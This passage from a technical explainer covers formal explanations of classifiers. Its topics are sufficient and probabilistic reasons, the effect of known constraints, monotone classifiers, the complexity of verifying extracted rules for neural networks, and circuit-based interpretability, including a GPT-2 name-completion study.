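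| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME consistently gives smaller explanations, but they were larger for one of the four networks. The speed-up on the last network also falls from 25-fold to about a quarter less time once VeriX+ has to guarantee that the reason is minimal. FAME's main advantage is that it works where exact methods don't. Boumazouza and colleagues also ran it on a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, trained on small photographs, and believe the resulting explanations are the first formal ones for such a complex architecture.

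All these reasons guarantee less than the definition at the start of this section requires. They guarantee the answer only if each of the other pixels changes by at most 0.05 for digits or 0.01 for signs, where the full range from black to white is normally 1. They don't cover an image with the same 225 pixels and a completely different background. Adding features can't overturn a sufficient reason, but allowing larger pixel changes can, so a reason that holds within 0.05 may fail within 0.1.

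Another way to save time is to shrink the network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) proposes an algorithm that first finds a reason for a smaller, abstract network. This network is built so that any reason sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original, though the reason may contain unnecessary features. The algorithm then restores detail to the network step by step. Each step can only remove features from the reason, and the final reason is provably minimal for the original network.

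The architecture can make the task easier too. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) considers networks that have a separate small subnetwork for each feature and add up the results, so the worst case for one feature doesn't depend on the others. With two classes, we can calculate how much each feature could reduce the predicted class's lead, then drop features from the explanation, smallest reduction first, stopping before their combined effect could erase the lead. The features that remain form a minimum reason. But these networks can't represent interactions between features, so they couldn't learn that being a penguin matters less on a plane.

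### When a reason is too long to read

A reason with 225 pixels is too long to read as a rule, but it can be displayed as a picture. For features with names, Izza and colleagues assume that people can handle about seven, plus or minus two. Many sufficient reasons exceed this limit, which is a rough guide borrowed from psychology.

Some explanations are long because they contain unnecessary conditions. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that for some functions, any decision tree must have paths with arbitrarily more conditions than a sufficient reason needs. They also give fast algorithms for removing the extra conditions.

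Other reasons are long because of the function itself. The earlier unit comes on only when more than half of its 21 inputs are true, so no algorithm can find a sufficient reason for "on" with fewer than 11 features.

### What known constraints change

The definition covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. If we know which combinations can't occur, we can leave them out, and a smaller set of features may then be sufficient.

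Cooper and Amgoud show this with two unnamed features, which we can call `penguin` and `bird`. The constraint is that every penguin is a bird. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if at least one of the features is 1, and we ask why it outputs 0 for a cat. Without the constraint, the only sufficient reason is that the cat is neither a penguin nor a bird, but with the constraint, not being a bird is enough.

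But constraints can also produce misleading reasons. Suppose another classifier outputs 1 for everything that isn't a penguin. For the cat, "not a penguin" is a sufficient reason. Under the constraint that every penguin is a bird, "not a bird" is also sufficient, although the classifier never uses the `bird` feature. Cooper and Amgoud remove such reasons by comparing how many possible inputs each one covers. They keep "not a penguin", which covers cats and robins, and drop "not a bird", which covers only cats.

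The number of such reasons can be very large. In another of their examples, a classifier copies its last feature, and a constraint makes that feature true exactly when at least a threshold number of the others are. With 21 features and a threshold of 10, 184,756 minimal reasons each consist of ten of the first 20 features, and only one contains the feature the classifier uses.

A constraint is itself a rule. Adding one leaves every sufficient reason sufficient, because there are fewer inputs to check, but a reason may no longer be minimal, as happened to "neither a penguin nor a bird". Removing a constraint can make a reason insufficient. If a clerk records a penguin and forgets to tick "bird", the first classifier outputs 1 for that record, and "not a bird" is no longer a sufficient reason for 0. A reason that depends on constraints is therefore guaranteed to remain sufficient only while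 the data people enter satisfy those constraints.

### Accepting a small chance of error

A reason can be much shorter if it only has to be right most of the time. The precision of a set S is the share of inputs that get the answer c among those that agree with v on S. Izza and colleagues call S sufficient in the probabilistic sense if its precision is at least some threshold δ:

```
Pr( κ(x) = c  |  x agrees with v on S )  ≥  δ
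```

With δ = 1, this is the original definition. With a lower δ, adding a feature can make a sufficient set insufficient.

For example, suppose a classifier has three features: whether a bird is healthy or injured, which of 12 species it is (one is the penguin), and which of five places it is in (a plane, a helicopter, a ship, a beach or a zoo). The classifier's answer is `flies` for every healthy bird except a penguin on a ship, on a beach or in a zoo. It is never `flies` for an injured bird. We want to explain the answer `flies` for a healthy penguin in a plane. All 120 combinations of feature values count equally.

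| Features we fix | Inputs that fit | Of these, `flies` | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| healthy | 60 | 57 | 0.95 |
| healthy, penguin | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| healthy, penguin, plane | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

If δ is 0.9, "healthy" is sufficient, "healthy" and "penguin" together are not, and all three features are. The number of inputs with the answer `flies` falls in every row, but precision also depends on the number that fit, and this can fall faster or more slowly. A user who accepts "healthy birds fly" at 95% has accepted a default rule, with penguins as an exception and the plane as an exception to the exception. (Fixing "healthy" and "plane" also gives a precision of 1.0, so these two features form an ordinary sufficient reason.)

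The precision also depends on how common each input is. Izza and colleagues assume that all combinations of feature values are equally likely. If 11 of every 12 birds were penguins, the precision of "healthy" would drop from 0.95 to 0.45 for the same classifier.

### How Izza and colleagues find probabilistic reasons

Because precision can rise or fall as we drop features, dropping any single feature from a set may take the precision below the threshold δ even though some smaller subset meets it. Checking for such a subset would mean testing many subsets, so Izza and colleagues look for locally minimal reasons, which are sets that meet the threshold but fall below it if any one feature is dropped.

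They use the same procedure as before, but with a precision test. In one example, a classifier guesses from five radio stations whether a listener is young. The listener likes stations 1 and 5 and dislikes the others, and the classifier's answer is "young". Stations 1, 2 and 5 form an ordinary sufficient reason, so the procedure starts there, with δ = 0.85:

- Without station 1, the precision is 6/8, or 0.75, so station 1 stays.
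- Without station 2, it is 7/8, or 0.875, so station 2 goes.
- Without station 5 as well, it is 9/16, or about 0.56, so station 5 stays.

The result is that the listener likes stations 1 and 5.

One pass isn't always enough, though, because the argument for stopping after one relied on monotonicity. Suppose we explain the healthy penguin in the plane with δ = 0.9, testing health, then place, then species. Health must stay, and so must place, since "healthy" and "penguin" together have a precision of only 0.40. Species can go. That leaves "healthy" and "plane", and now place can go too, because "healthy" alone has a precision of 0.95. The algorithm Izza and colleagues published makes only one pass, so it can miss this second removal. Repeating the pass until nothing changes would fix that.

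The method worked well in their experiments. The table shows the average number of features in locally minimal reasons for four decision trees, next to the number of conditions on each tree's own path.

| Task | Path | δ = 1 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census records | 10.7 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Spam | 8.5 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Chess endgames | 6.6 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
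| Letters of the alphabet | 11.8 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.8 |

Relaxing the guarantee halved the length of the reasons for spam but hardly changed it for letters. Finding a locally minimal reason took about 0.01 seconds or less on average, while finding the smallest possible one took up to 18 seconds. For the census tree with δ = 0.90, 96% of the locally minimal reasons contained no smaller set that met the threshold.

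Izza and colleagues also tested Anchors, with a target precision of 95%. On the spam tree, its explanations averaged 28 features and had a precision of 65%, even when the researchers gave it samples drawn evenly from all inputs. When they gave it the original training data, the explanations were shorter but no more precise. The second test is less fair to Anchors because the researchers still measured precision over all inputs equally.

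None of these results concern neural networks. Measuring precision exactly requires counting the inputs that get each answer. This is easy for a decision tree, because each input follows exactly one path and we can count the inputs on each path separately. For classifiers that are general logical circuits, finding the smallest probabilistic reason is hard for NP^PP, a class of problems that combine searching with counting and are probably much harder than those in NP. An analyst could extract a tree from a network and explain the tree instead, but 95% precision for the tree guarantees nothing about the network on inputs where the two disagree.

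### Why monotone classifiers are easier

If a classifier computes a monotone function, a single run can test whether a set of features is sufficient to keep its output on. We fix those features at their current values, set all the others to their lowest values, and run the classifier. If the output is still on, it will stay on whatever values the other features take, because raising an input can't turn it off.

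Finding a minimal reason therefore takes only one run per feature. For the unit with 21 equal inputs, 21 runs produce a reason with 11 features, although a complete list of rules for that unit needs 352,716 lines. Explaining one answer can thus take little computation even when a full description of the classifier is very long. The same test works when some inputs always count against the answer, as `penguin` did in the two-unit bird network, if we set those inputs to their highest values instead. Izza and colleagues list monotone classifiers among the families for which finding one minimal reason is tractable, and *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) is about them.

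Finding the smallest reason can still be hard. Suppose everyone is present, and an output is on exactly when each of several committees has at least one member present. A sufficient reason is then a group of people that includes someone from every committee. Finding the smallest such group is a well-known NP-hard problem, and threshold units with positive weights can represent it. *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks* (El-Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks, 2023) addresses the search for smallest reasons in monotone networks.

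Monotone functions also limit when precision can fall. If all inputs are on or off and independent, fixing another input at the value that favours the answer can't lower precision. Precision can fall only when we fix an input at an unfavourable value, as we did with "penguin" in the example. An explanation that lists only favourable features therefore never loses precision as it gets longer, but the user may still learn an unfavourable fact that it left out.

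### Checking a whole list of rules

Sufficient reasons explain individual answers. An extracted list of rules is supposed to describe the network everywhere, and Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studied how hard it is to verify such a list. In this work, a rule is a statement that whenever the input meets one condition, the output meets another. Wurm considers three properties:

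| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The rules apply to a network | No input makes the network break a rule |
| The rules are consistent | Some network obeys all of them |
| The rules are exhaustive | They allow at most one output for each input |

Checking whether rules apply is co-NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This is true for rules about ranges of single features or weighted sums of features, M-of-N rules, and rules stating that an output is monotone. It is also true for networks with only on-or-off units.

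If we know which units are active for a supposed counterexample, the rest of the network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly. But the number of possible patterns of active units doubles with each unit. To prove that no method can avoid this search in general, Wurm builds a network from a logical formula so that the output reaches 1 only if some input satisfies the formula. The rule "the output stays below 1" then holds exactly when nothing satisfies the formula, so a fast way to check rules would also solve satisfiability problems quickly.

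Consistency and exhaustiveness depend only on the rules, not on a particular network. Deciding either is co-NP-hard if the conditions can involve weighted sums. In one of Wurm's examples, one rule gives 0 for every x up to 0 and another gives 1 for every x from −1 to 1. These rules are inconsistent because they contradict each other at 0, and they are not exhaustive because neither gives an output for 2.

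Consistency is stricter than it sounds. Take the rules "0 if x ≤ 0" and "1 if x > 0". No input satisfies both conditions, but no ReLU network with a single numerical output obeys both rules, because its output can't jump from 0 to 1. (A network that outputs a class label can obey them.)

Adding a rule can turn consistent rules into contradictory ones, or rules that left some outputs open into exhaustive ones, but it cannot do the reverse. Rules that are all true of the same network are always consistent, since that network satisfies them. The unordered loan rules gave Ana two answers, so at least one rule must have been wrong about the bank's network. A solver that searched for contradictions could have found a case like hers before she applied.

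To check an ordered list or a list with default negation in this way, an analyst first has to write out each rule's full conditions, which can make the list much longer.

Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules. Alviano and colleagues came close when they tested rules on emotion-recognition networks, but those rules came from psychologists, not from an extraction algorithm.

### Explanations made of network parts

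Some researchers explain an answer by pointing to parts of the network instead of features of the input. Sawant and Krejčí describe this work as a search for circuits, small subnetworks responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers propose what a circuit does, then test this by changing activations inside the network. In a transformer, the parts add their results to a shared total, so one part can cancel what another adds.

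Suppose a network adds up the contributions of three parts and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Part A contributes 1, B contributes −2 and C contributes 3. The full network totals 2, so it answers "yes". A researcher who switches off everything except A gets a total of 1 and the same answer, but adding B back brings the total to −1 and changes the answer to "no". Like "healthy" in the penguin example, the circuit {A} is sufficient by itself but can stop being sufficient when more is added.

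Real networks do contain parts that work against the answer. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They found attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, that copy the name "Mary" to the output. They also found heads that make that name less likely, and speculated that these keep the model from being too confident. A circuit with only the copying heads would overstate how strongly the model favours "Mary". When the researchers switched off the copying heads, other heads partly compensated, so a head that seemed unimportant in one test mattered in another.

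We can also get a guarantee like that of a sufficient reason here, by requiring the answer to stay the same whatever values the other parts take, instead of switching them off. In the example with three parts, suppose A and B can each be anything from 0 to 1 and the third part stays at 3. The total is at least 3 − 2 = 1, so the third part is sufficient by itself, and adding other parts to the circuit can't change that. Part A isn't sufficient, because the total falls to −1 if B is 1 and the third part is 0.

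This stronger test has the same drawbacks as before. The researcher has to prove that no combination of values changes the answer, which is another verification problem, and choose the range of values to allow. The parts of a network also depend on one another, so many combinations may never occur. Including them is safe but may add unnecessary parts to the circuit, just as ignoring the link between penguins and birds made the reason for the cat longer than necessary.
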